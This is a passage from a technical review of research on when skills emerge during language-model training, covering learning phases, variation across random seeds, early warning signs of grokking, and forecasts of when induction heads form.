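Here y lists the other tasks' accuracies at that point, k lists how similar their function vectors are to the removed task's, and K contains the similarities among those vectors. The constant λ limits overfitting, and I is the identity matrix. In effect, a task's predicted accuracy depends most on the tasks whose function vectors are most similar to its own.

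For 26 composite tasks in nine models, the predictions had an average R² of .68 to .84, and the average error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. In one 7-billion-parameter model, R² was .99 for translating a French word into English capitals but only .51 for translating an English word into French capitals.

When Liu and colleagues predicted composite tasks from simple tasks alone, the average error rose in every model, by a mean of 13.5 points. R² fell in seven models but rose slightly in the other two. It could rise despite the larger error because they computed it as a squared correlation, which measures whether the predicted and actual curves have the same shape, not whether one is consistently too high. The simple tasks therefore still predicted roughly when accuracy would rise, but predicted its level poorly. Liu and colleagues take the larger error as a sign that combining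 skills is a separate difficulty, which performance on the simple tasks doesn't reveal.

The method can fill in a learning curve that nobody measured, but an engineer can't use it during a run to predict when the next skill will appear. Its prediction for a given step uses the other tasks' accuracies at that same step, and computing a function vector requires a model that can already do the task.

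### Phases that all models share

Measuring general behaviour instead of particular skills reveals a different kind of regularity. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested over 1,400 checkpoints on more than 110,000 words in ordinary sentences. It compared the probability a model gave each word with three simple cues: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in the training data, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

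Every model went through the same phases in training. First, its predictions came to follow word frequency. Then frequency had less influence and longer word sequences had more. The match with two-word sequences peaked first, then the match with three-word sequences, and so on up to five. In the last phase, the changes slowed. When frequency mattered most, the three cues accounted for 86–98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

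The sequence of phases doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV, with six seeds each. Models with the same seed were trained on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least .93, even across architectures. However, the Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained for only 4,000 steps.

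The dates of the phases were less regular than their order. Among Pythia models, larger ones generally entered each phase earlier. In another family, with two sizes of GPT-2-style model, the larger size entered them later. Counting tokens instead of steps didn't make the dates agree better. The Pythia models processed about two million tokens per step and the others about half a million, yet the others generally needed fewer steps. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite effect of batch size, so a timing law for one kind of event can't simply stand in for another. (The two groups of models also trained on different data, which may account for some of the difference.)

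Studies of internal features also point to a common order. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) followed individual features through training using crosscoders, which describe the internal vectors of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Most features began to form around one point, and more complex ones formed later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia checkpoints after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens. Early features often responded to single tokens, while later ones responded to whole grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off, so a model can keep reorganizing a concept well after behavioural tests indicate that it has learned it.

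In one case, researchers showed that an internal structure has to form before a skill can develop properly. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), studied BERT, an earlier kind of language model that fills in missing words. They found that certain attention heads abruptly began to follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, and that grammatical skill improved afterwards. When they suppressed this attention pattern throughout training, the skill did not develop properly. Suppressing it only briefly at the start improved the final model, apparently because the pattern competes with other useful things the model could learn.

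### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

The studies of shared order mostly average over many words or compare models that were each trained only once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, later published at ICML, a peer-reviewed conference, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained the same model up to 250 times with different random seeds.

In one experiment, 200 small transformers of each size trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most runs had either high or low accuracy, with few in between. As the models got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually over the same range of sizes.

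A researcher who trains only one model of each size can mistake this gradual change for a threshold. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. The first success then comes at the smallest size 20% of the time, at the second 32%, at the third 29% and at the fourth 15%. Researchers who each trained one model per size would report sudden jumps at different sizes. Zhao and colleagues trained all their models on the same data and found that performance jumped sharply with size for some random seeds and improved smoothly for others.

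Models with one or two layers never learned to add longer numbers, but some with three layers did. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Larger models were not always more reliable. In a counting task, fewer runs succeeded as width increased over some range, which lowered average accuracy even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

The runs formed two clusters under all-or-nothing scoring, and they still did when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about harsh scores therefore doesn't explain the split.

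Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. The results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters were:

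| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Result across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

Since random guessing scores 25%, a score near zero means that the model failed to give one of the permitted answers. The split therefore mainly reflects whether the model learned the answer format, not how much it knew. With 10% of MMLU questions in the data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format in every run. Across runs, the loss on MMLU also formed clusters, but the loss on the training text followed a smooth distribution with a single peak. An engineer who monitors only the overall loss can therefore miss that two runs differ completely in one skill.

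In a third experiment, the two clusters reflected two different rules. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Almost all six-layer models applied one rule or the other consistently, and the seed determined which. Adding sentences with nested clauses made the correct rule more likely, but some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the added sentences had nested clauses. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

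Zhao and colleagues measured the outcome at the end of training, so their results don't show when each successful run acquired the skill or whether the failed runs would have acquired it later. The addition models had trained until they fitted their training data, but grokking shows that a network can begin to generalize long after that. If emergence times ranged from step 5,000 to step 20,000 and training stopped at step 10,000, the runs would also form two clusters. The experiment on questions is clearer evidence of different outcomes, because the failed runs had settled on a different rule.

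### Scattered dates

In an unreviewed preprint, Baherwani and colleagues directly measured when models acquired four skills during training. They used ten runs of each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters. They tested each skill with a single prompt and counted it as acquired when the model's most likely next token was the correct one. In one task, the model received the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. The other three were completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something.

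Runs learned to continue the repeated numbers at widely scattered points in training. Some runs of the smaller models never did, but all ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were at most 1,000 steps apart.

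Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one before it to find out what had changed. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded where each attention head attended. Then they ran it through the earlier checkpoint, forcing one head at a time to attend to the same places. They selected the 16 heads for which this raised the probability of the correct token most, and imposed the later attention patterns on all of them at once. This recovered most of the improvement, even though the rest of the earlier checkpoint was unchanged.

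So by the earlier checkpoint, most of what the model needed apart from those attention patterns was already in place. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the last missing part of an induction circuit is quick to learn. We learn less about the long wait beforehand, because the two checkpoints are close together and the experiment doesn't show how early the other parts had formed. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large gain more likely.

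A single prompt is a noisy measure of a skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that, within the same run, a copying skill emerged at different times on different prompts for the same task. All ten of the largest models passed the main copying test, but only seven could answer every prompt in a test with several. In those seven, the 16 most important attention heads for one prompt included about six of the top 16 for another on average, compared with one or two expected by chance. The prompts therefore seem to share much of a circuit, but a model may learn to apply it to them at different times. Some of the variation in timing between runs probably comes from variation between prompts, and an average over many prompts would vary less.

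The same Pythia runs look far more regular in Michaelov and colleagues' measurements. The extra runs come from PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025. Liu and colleagues report that van der Wal's group found consistent learning phases across seeds and model sizes. Michaelov and colleagues found that the curves for different seeds were almost indistinguishable, apart from small differences in the first ten steps. Averaging explains the contrast, because even if every word's probability jumped at an unpredictable moment, the average over 100,000 words would follow nearly the same curve in each run.

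The scatter also means that experiments on timing need many runs. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether skills would emerge earlier in models with 160 million parameters if they were trained on artificial data before ordinary text. They used nested brackets in some runs and simple grid patterns in others. The ability to repeat a word from the context emerged earlier, but the ability to continue a list did not consistently do so. They caution that four seeds are too few for a firm conclusion. If emergence times had a standard deviation of 50% of their mean, an experiment would need about 100 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% shift. With a standard deviation of 16%, about 11 runs in each group would be enough.

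### Can both findings be true?

The two sets of findings could both hold if the order of skills and the average step at which each emerges are regular, while the step in a single run varies, most of all for rare skills and skills with many parts. The order can stay mostly stable despite this variation if the averages are far enough apart. Suppose that the step at which each skill emerges varies independently between runs, with a standard deviation of 20% of its average. Two skills that emerge at steps 1,000 and 2,000 on average would swap places in about one run in 80. If the averages were 1,000 and 1,100, they would swap in more than one run in three.

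The tasks of Liu and colleagues range from copying a string to three-step arithmetic, so models learn them at very different times on average and should learn them in a similar order. Among skills of similar difficulty, the order should depend on the random seed, and an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues confirms this. They trained a transformer to produce 16 output bits, each the parity of three of 16 input bits. The outputs were about equally hard, and the transformer learned them one at a time, in an order and at times that varied with the seed. The order is therefore regular only to the extent that skills differ in difficulty or frequency.

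The evidence that average dates are regular is weaker. Larger Pythia models acquire Baherwani's four skills earlier on average. But Michaelov and colleagues found the opposite trend in the GPT-2-style family, and Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of size on induction heads. Liu and colleagues also note that the absolute dates differ between their models. Average dates seem to be regular only within a single model family trained with a single recipe.

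The average step at which runs acquire a skill is also hard to interpret when some runs never acquire it. Leaving those runs out makes the average too early, especially for small models, which fail most often. The averages could therefore understate the advantage of larger models. Reporting the share of runs that have acquired the skill by each step would be more informative.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn sooner partly because they have more attention heads, each of which searches independently for the right pattern. Adding heads did speed up learning in their artificial tasks, and Singh and colleagues also found that an induction circuit formed sooner in a network with more heads. The benefit of more heads is therefore well supported, but there is less support for independent search as the explanation. Extra width helped little in Barak and colleagues' parity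 experiments, which counts against it.

Chance seems to matter most when a skill is close to the limit of what a model can learn from its data in the time available, rather than when it is rarest. A larger model reaches that limit at a lower frequency of the skill in the data. In Zhao's experiment with MMLU, outcomes varied most when the share of questions was intermediate, since nearly every run failed with few questions and every run succeeded with many. In a two-layer linear network, a skill with a tenth of the strength takes about ten times as long to emerge and its timing varies by ten times as many steps, so the variation is the same percentage of the wait.

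The evidence on skills with many parts goes against the proposal. An induction head needs three parts, but in the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, the time at which it formed varied by no more than 16% between seeds. In one grokking experiment by Truong and colleagues, the delay varied by about 19%, although the network had to form a whole circuit. Both structures are larger than a single attention pattern, yet their timing was fairly steady. The tasks they perform came up constantly in training, whereas working out which of two people receives something probably matters for few predictions in ordinary text. Most Pythia-sized models with around 124 million parameters never learned to do this.

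No experiment has yet varied a skill's frequency and its number of parts separately in a language model and recorded when the skill appeared in many runs. Liu and colleagues studied many skills but did not repeat the training with different seeds. Zhao and colleagues used many seeds but did not report when skills appeared. Baherwani and colleagues reported this timing for ten seeds, but only for four skills and mostly with one prompt per skill.

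"Random" here means only that the seed changes the result. Someone who knew the starting weights and the order of the data could in principle repeat the run. In Barak's parity tasks and Rydel's grid tasks, both artificial, the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data. The balance may be different for language models. Dodge and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that the two contributed equally to the variation in performance when finished models were adapted to new tasks. Some of this variation should become visible as a run proceeds, and some researchers claim that much of it can be predicted from when a precursor appears in the same run.

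## Warning signs in the loss, the curvature and the representations

Nanda and colleagues' progress measures for modular addition require a description of the finished circuit. For most language model skills, nobody has such a description, and an engineer may not know which skill will emerge. Several researchers have therefore looked for general warning signs, such as oscillations in the loss, changes in the curvature of the loss surface, or changes in how the model's internal vectors are arranged.

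A signal can serve as a forecast only if it changes before the skill appears. The number of training steps between the two is the signal's lead time. The signal must also not show the same change in runs where the skill never appears, since that would be a false alarm. If every run in an experiment learns the skill, researchers can measure lead times but not how often the signal gives false alarms.

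### Oscillations in the loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of grokking in the first few hundred steps of training. They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic tables, including addition modulo 97. In one run, the network fitted half of the table in under 300 steps but took about 7,000 to generalize. In runs that generalized, the training loss tended to oscillate instead of falling smoothly.

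To measure the oscillation, they filtered out the slow downward trend of the loss and summed the squares of what remained, a quantity called the signal's energy. A loss that swings by 0.1 around its trend has 100 times the energy of one that swings by 0.01. For many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, they compared the energy over the first 400 steps with validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. Energy and accuracy formed similar patterns when plotted on a grid of the two settings. The researchers suggest that engineers could use the early energy to decide which runs to abandon as unlikely to grok.

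In their explanation, the weights travel along a valley with steep walls and a nearly flat floor. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the weights' distance from the floor by 1 − ηc, where c is the curvature of the walls. With η = 0.1 and c = 21, the factor is −1.1, so the weights jump from one wall to the other and the loss rises by 21% per step until the weights reach a less steep part of the valley. Meanwhile they move slowly along the floor, which could explain the delay.

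The experiment included runs that failed to generalize, but similar patterns on two grids don't give a false-alarm rate. Notsawo and colleagues also count every run that generalizes as grokking, with or without a delay, so the signal is about whether a network will generalize, not when. Each point on the grid has its own learning rate and weight decay, which the engineer knows before training starts, so earlier results at the same settings might predict the outcome just as well. A stronger test would compare seeds at a single setting. More energy isn't always a good sign, since large learning rates increased the oscillations without directly leading to grokking.

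### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the balance between competing solutions shifts as the amount of data grows. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, start from its formula for the free energy of a solution, which is approximately

nL + λ log n

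Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss, and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. As in the earlier free-energy example, the solution with the lowest total is favored, but here the complexity penalty grows with the amount of data. It grows far more slowly than the loss term.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the region of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the loss is a² + b², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A solution is degenerate if some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, and more degenerate solutions have a lower λ. The two-weight network with the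 loss ½(1 − ab)² has degenerate solutions, because doubling a and halving b doesn't change its output.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 5. The complex solution wins once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, which happens at about 4,200 examples:

| Examples | Advantage from lower loss | Penalty for complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | 330 to 1 for the simple solution |
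| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Even |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

Halving the loss gap moves the switch to about 9,100 examples. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, which can matter at these sizes. If those terms added 10 to the complex solution's total, the switch would come at about 5,300 examples.

These odds apply to a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights according to how well that setting fits the data. A simple solution can be more probable despite its higher loss because many more of the settings around it fit almost as well as it does. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single setting by following the local slope of the loss, without comparing the volumes of distant regions. It may stay at the simple solution long after n has passed the critical value, because the loss would have to rise before the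 weights could leave.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand how Bayesian inference and gradient descent are connected in general. They cite an encouraging case from Chen and colleagues, who studied small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it). Under both kinds of learning, the networks switched abruptly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated λ changed suddenly at the same time.

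### Developmental stages in a finished run

Hoogland and colleagues estimate λ at a checkpoint by letting the weights move randomly nearby, while the gradient and a spring-like pull towards the starting point hold them back. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 1,000 and the loss rises by 0.02 on average, the estimate is 20. In a degenerate region, the weights often move to settings with a low loss, so the estimate is low. The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached, but the estimates were stable when the pull was strong enough.

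They applied the method to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of estimates levelled off, then looked for changes within each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
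| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

Most stages therefore correspond to a recognizable development, although the method uses no information about induction heads. The fall in the estimate of λ while the previous-token heads were forming is harder to explain, because in the standard example of a transition, as in the table of odds, a learner moves to a solution with a higher λ. A second model, which had to infer a linear rule from examples in its context, also had stages in which the estimate fell, and during them it became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

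Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages in retrospect, by smoothing the curve of the whole run and finding its flat points. An engineer watching the run couldn't be sure of a flat point until later checkpoints arrived, and wouldn't know what the next stage would bring. The boundary at step 6,500 did come 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed. But the heads of the future circuit had begun to work together before that boundary, while their attention patterns still showed little sign of it. In both models, the researchers found no significant change after the last boundary, so by their measurements an alarm at every boundary would have been false at least once per run.

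### When the order of two updates matters

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, proposes a different measure of the loss surface, the commutator defect. It compares two routes from the current weights. One takes a step on batch A and then a step on batch B, and the other takes them in the opposite order. If the slopes were the same everywhere, both routes would end at the same place. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the lengths of the A step and the B step when each is taken from the starting point.

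For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss has slope w − 1 on batch A and 3(w + 1) on batch B. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, a step on A and then B gives w = −0.23, while a step on B and then A gives w = −0.17, a difference of 0.06. From the starting point, the steps on A and B have lengths 0.1 and 0.3, so the defect is 0.06/(0.1 × 0.3) = 2.

Xu tested the defect on two tasks besides modular arithmetic. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, it tracks how deeply brackets nest, after training on only 50 sequences. Xu counted a warning from the point where the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its initial level. Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked, and 11 of those had a warning beforehand. So did all 15 bracket runs that grokked. At slow learning rates, the warning came 3–10% of the way from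 the start of training to grokking.

For SCAN, the lead time roughly followed

lead = 0.149 · (grokking step)^1.18

For a run that groks at step 1,700, this formula gives a lead of about 970 steps. But for the slowest run, which took about 115,000 steps, it gives a lead of 140,000, which is longer than the run itself. The formula also can't determine when a run will grok from the time of the warning alone, because a warning at about step 730 is consistent with grokking at either step 1,700 or step 35,000. The engineer could choose between them using the learning rate, which varied between the runs, but then much of the prediction would come from the learning rate.

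Only one run on each task in these sweeps failed to grok, which is too few to give a useful false-alarm rate. The definition of the defect gives a reason to expect false alarms. If the curvature stays the same, the defect is inversely proportional to the size of the gradients. In the example with one weight, slopes a tenth as large at the starting point would raise the defect from 2 to 20. Gradients shrink when a network memorizes its training data, whether or not it later generalizes. Memorization alone could therefore trigger a warning, unless the curvature shrinks as well.

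Xu also changed the training updates directly. Perturbations that increased the defect sped up grokking by about 32% on SCAN and 50% on the bracket task, but had no effect in modular arithmetic. Suppressing movement outside the main directions of the weights' path delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This is evidence that such movement contributes to grokking, but it can also occur in runs that fail to grok.

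Another candidate warning sign was less consistent. Xu measured how much of the weights' movement lay along a single direction. This share fell before grokking in modular arithmetic and on the bracket task, but on SCAN it fell afterward.

### When internal vectors can form clusters

The preprint by Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, looks for the moment when a network's internal vectors become spread out enough to separate into clusters. A small probe tries to describe the vectors as several round clusters of equal width, without affecting the network's training. Its precision, β, is one divided by the variance of each cluster, so a high β means narrow clusters. The critical precision is

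β_c = 1 / (variance of the vectors in the direction where they vary most)

If the largest variance is 4, β_c is 0.25. At β = 0.2, the clusters are so wide that placing all their centres at the same point is locally best for the probe. At β = 0.3, moving the centres apart works better. The single-centre arrangement becomes unstable when the ratio β/β_c passes one, which makes this a bifurcation. The ratio can be computed without labels, but when it passes one also depends on the probe's starting precision and learning rate.

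Yang tested the ratio on grokking in 15 runs of modular addition. It passed 1 between steps 34 and 60 in every run, including three without weight decay that didn't grok within 50,000 steps. The ratio ended higher in those three than in the runs that grokked. As a warning of grokking, the crossing therefore came long in advance but had a false-alarm rate of 100%, though only three runs didn't grok.

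Yang interprets the crossing as the point where the network becomes able to grok, and argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and roughly when it will. In these experiments, though, the weight decay was enough to predict the timing without measuring the ratio. The time to grok was proportional to (weight decay)^−1.23 and rose from 8,900 steps at a decay of 1 to about 147,000 at 0.1. The failed runs are also less conclusive than they appear, because the networks with a weight decay of 0.1, which eventually grokked, hadn't done so by step 50,000 either.

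The paper's better-known result concerns individual features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Yang trained one with 2,048 features on vectors from a fully trained Pythia model. He took the 100 tokens that activated each feature most strongly and measured the feature's purity, the share of those tokens that belonged to their most common part of speech. A feature that responds only to verbs has a purity of 1, while 100 random tokens score about 0.22.

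Yang ranked the features by their purity at step 1,000 of 20,000. The top tenth ended training with an average purity of 0.82, and the bottom tenth with 0.47. The average over all active features was 0.58 in one of the three runs, so choosing the features that rank highest early works clearly better than choosing at random. Before about step 200, a feature's purity had almost no correlation with its final purity. By step 1,000 the correlation was 0.41, and it was similar for features that respond to rare tokens and features that respond to common ones.

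This method forecasts which features will become pure, but not when. Unlike the ratio, it also requires part-of-speech labels. The language model had already finished training, so the experiment concerns how a dictionary of features forms, not how the model first learned the underlying concepts. Early and late purity would also be correlated if features simply changed slowly, so the correlation is only weak evidence for the bifurcation theory.

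In a separate experiment, Yang altered the training of an image network. With two of the alterations, the ratio departed from its normal course at epoch 2, about eight epochs before the network's accuracy at grouping images did. One altered network ended with 25% accuracy and the other with 70%, compared with 55% for the normal one. The early departure therefore indicated that something had changed, but not whether the result would be better or worse. Yang ran each condition once and chose the thresholds afterwards.

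### Five measures on the same runs

*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an unaffiliated researcher, compared several signals on the same tasks. Transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, learned eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, including copying, sorting and multiplication. A task counted as learned when accuracy exceeded 10% at five checkpoints in a row.

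The most promising measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the final layer's vectors use across 200 examples of a task. It is 2 if the vectors spread evenly over two directions, and about 1.4 if the shares are 90% and 10%. RankMe collapsed in the first 200 steps on every task and at every model size. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every size, perhaps because numbers arranged on a circle need only two dimensions.

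To decide whether a measure leads, Billa compared its changes with changes in performance, shifted one curve by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction, and found the shift with the strongest correlation. The results for the smallest model were:

| Measure | What it describes | Cases in which it led | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Directions used by the internal vectors | 86% | 1 second |
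| Fisher effective rank | Directions used by the gradients of single examples | 62% | 85 seconds |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of the gradients across the data | 50% | 15 seconds |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | Steepest curvature of the loss | 17% | 30 seconds |
| Local learning coefficient | Degeneracy of the loss surface | 0% | 11 seconds |

A random best shift would indicate a lead in 20 of 41 cases, or 49%, so the 50% for gradient covariance is no evidence of a warning. The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as performance in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other. This largely agrees with Hoogland and colleagues, who claimed only that their stages coincide with changes in the model, although Billa contrasts the two results. A lead shorter than the gap between checkpoints, which was 100 to 500 steps for most of these events, would also count as simultaneous.

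RankMe led by a median of about 700 steps in the smallest model. In larger models, it led less often overall, because they learned the easy tasks during the initial collapse. On the hard tasks, it still led in at least 75% of cases at the four sizes reported. But every model learned every task, so the experiment has no negative runs. The correlation method also needs complete curves, which an engineer doesn't have in the middle of a run.

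Billa then tested whether the lowest value of RankMe could predict the order in which a model would learn the tasks. It separated easy from hard tasks in 88% of pairs, but the task descriptions alone were enough to do that. Among pairs of easy tasks, it gave the right order only 27% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The hardest test used pairs whose order depends on model size. For example, at the middle level of difficulty, the smallest model learned addition at step 6,000 and modular arithmetic at step 8,000, while the next size up learned modular arithmetic at step 6,000 and addition at step 8,500. RankMe predicted the direction of such reversals 26% of the time.

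The lead also failed to carry over to language models. Pythia models went through the same early collapse, but in the 160-million-parameter model, RankMe for particular skills changed after performance did. Results were mixed in the 410-million-parameter model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, nothing distinctive happened around step 65,000, when its arithmetic is known to improve suddenly. Billa suggests that ordinary text doesn't separate skills as cleanly as the artificial tasks do. Some tests also had as few as 16 examples. RankMe also isn't fully independent of the skill, since someone has to supply examples of the task.

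### Detection and forecasting

A long lead time is easy to get if false alarms don't count. An alarm that goes off at step 40 of every run comes before almost everything the network learns. If 20 of 100 runs grok, that alarm is right 20 times and wrong 80. The crossing of Yang's ratio behaved like this alarm in the grokking experiment, so it detects a change in the representation but doesn't forecast generalization.

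The local learning coefficient is also best suited to detection. Researchers can use it to find where in a run something changed, even if they don't know what to look for, and then examine those checkpoints for new circuits. RankMe and the commutator defect are candidates for forecasting because both often move early. However, these experiments don't establish a reliable false-alarm rate for either measure, and neither can predict when a jump will happen without further information.

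Early oscillations come closest to a forecast of whether a network will generalize, because Notsawo and colleagues compared networks that generalized with networks that did not. Researchers still need to test whether the oscillations improve on a forecast based on the training settings alone. Such testing matters in practice. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes a label-free probe that appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning but then raised false alarms on new runs in a preregistered test.

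## Forecasting a named capability from the circuit that precedes it

An engineer who knows which skill to expect and which component must form first can monitor that component instead of a general warning sign. For induction heads, the component is the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues made the induction jump happen earlier by building the previous-token step into the architecture, so there is good reason to think that induction can't appear until that step is in place. Two unreviewed preprints from July 2026, by Howe and by Dong, use when this head forms to predict when induction appears.

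### What makes a forecast

Howe sets out rules for scoring such predictions. The event to predict is the first time the score for the skill passes a fixed threshold. Howe twice tried using half of a run's best score instead, but outliers made that threshold unreliable both times. The forecaster may use only what the run has logged so far and may raise only one alarm. Lead time is counted from that alarm. An alarm after the event scores zero, and failing to raise one in a run that acquires the skill counts as a miss. A complete forecast also gives an interval of dates, and the share of events that fall inside these intervals should match the forecaster's stated confidence.

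Negative runs, in which the skill does not form, vary in how useful they are for measuring false alarms. Some ended too soon, so an alarm in them may be premature rather than wrong. In others, the network has settled on the wrong structure. The most useful are runs that the experimenter designs so that the skill cannot form. Howe allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and requires at least five negative runs on each side of any split between calibration and testing. Even then, a rule that gives a false alarm in 45% of negative runs has a one in 20 chance of giving none in five.

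Finally, the forecaster must fix every setting before the test runs start. Howe recorded the settings in a public code repository, but not with an independent registry.

A signal that appears long before grokking may still be a poor predictor of when grokking happens. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, also an unreviewed preprint, Sivasankar (2026) followed 180 small transformers on nine tasks, such as multiplication modulo 97. The signal was the moment when roughly half of the hidden units in one layer responded most strongly to the same pattern. On most tasks this usually happened before grokking, but the rank correlation between the two times was only 0.18 within tasks. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network also fit the training data before grokking, and on average this came even earlier than the signal.

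In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the signal and grokking varied more than the time of grokking. For multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation was 1,110 steps for the gap and 549 steps for the grokking time. Waiting for the signal and adding the average gap would have given a worse prediction than ignoring the signal and guessing the average grokking time. A precursor improves predictions made this way only if the gap after it varies less than the time at which the skill appears. Sivasankar has withdrawn an earlier version's claim that the signal was the earliest available predictor.

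### Thirty runs that differ only by seed

The previous-token head passes that test in Howe's main experiment. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, with identical settings but different seeds, on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it. Passages repeated within the context at varying distances, so the model couldn't copy by position alone. Howe counted induction as present once the model's advantage on repeated text was at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. The alarm went off when the previous-token score of a first-layer head reached 0.10.

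The precursor's alarm dates and the emergence dates had a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarms came a median of 975 steps before emergence, with a range of 825 to 1,125. A rule based on the training loss had the same correlation to three decimals, but its median lead was 50 steps, and it detected the jump when it was already under way. Howe had registered rank correlation alone as the measure of success, and by that measure the precursor did no better than the loss. Howe now argues that forecasters should always report both correlation and lead.

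Howe then turned the alarm into an interval and tested it on other runs:

| Test runs | What was new | Forecast interval | Events inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 held-out seeds | Only the seed | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | The same | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different language | The same | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

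The intervals held up, but they improve only modestly on a simple guess. All 30 original runs acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts the same step for all of them because it uses only batch size and context size. Someone who had trained a few such runs could have guessed step 6,525 for every run before training began and been off by at most 875 steps. The precursor reduces this error to about 150 steps either way, but only after about 85% of the steps before induction have passed.

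The third blind test was also much easier to pass than the other two. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the interval runs from about 6,100 to 7,480, which makes it 1,375 steps wide instead of 300, and nearly as wide as the range of dates in the original 30 runs. The five events fell between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm step, so a narrower interval would have succeeded, but Howe had not committed to one.

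### A language built to fool the rule

To measure false alarms in the original language, Howe trained ten models on text without repetition and five single-layer models, which cannot form the usual induction circuit. None triggered an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but its score never exceeded 0.061 in those ten models, because the next token in this language depends only on the current one. Attending to the token before it therefore doesn't help unless passages repeat.

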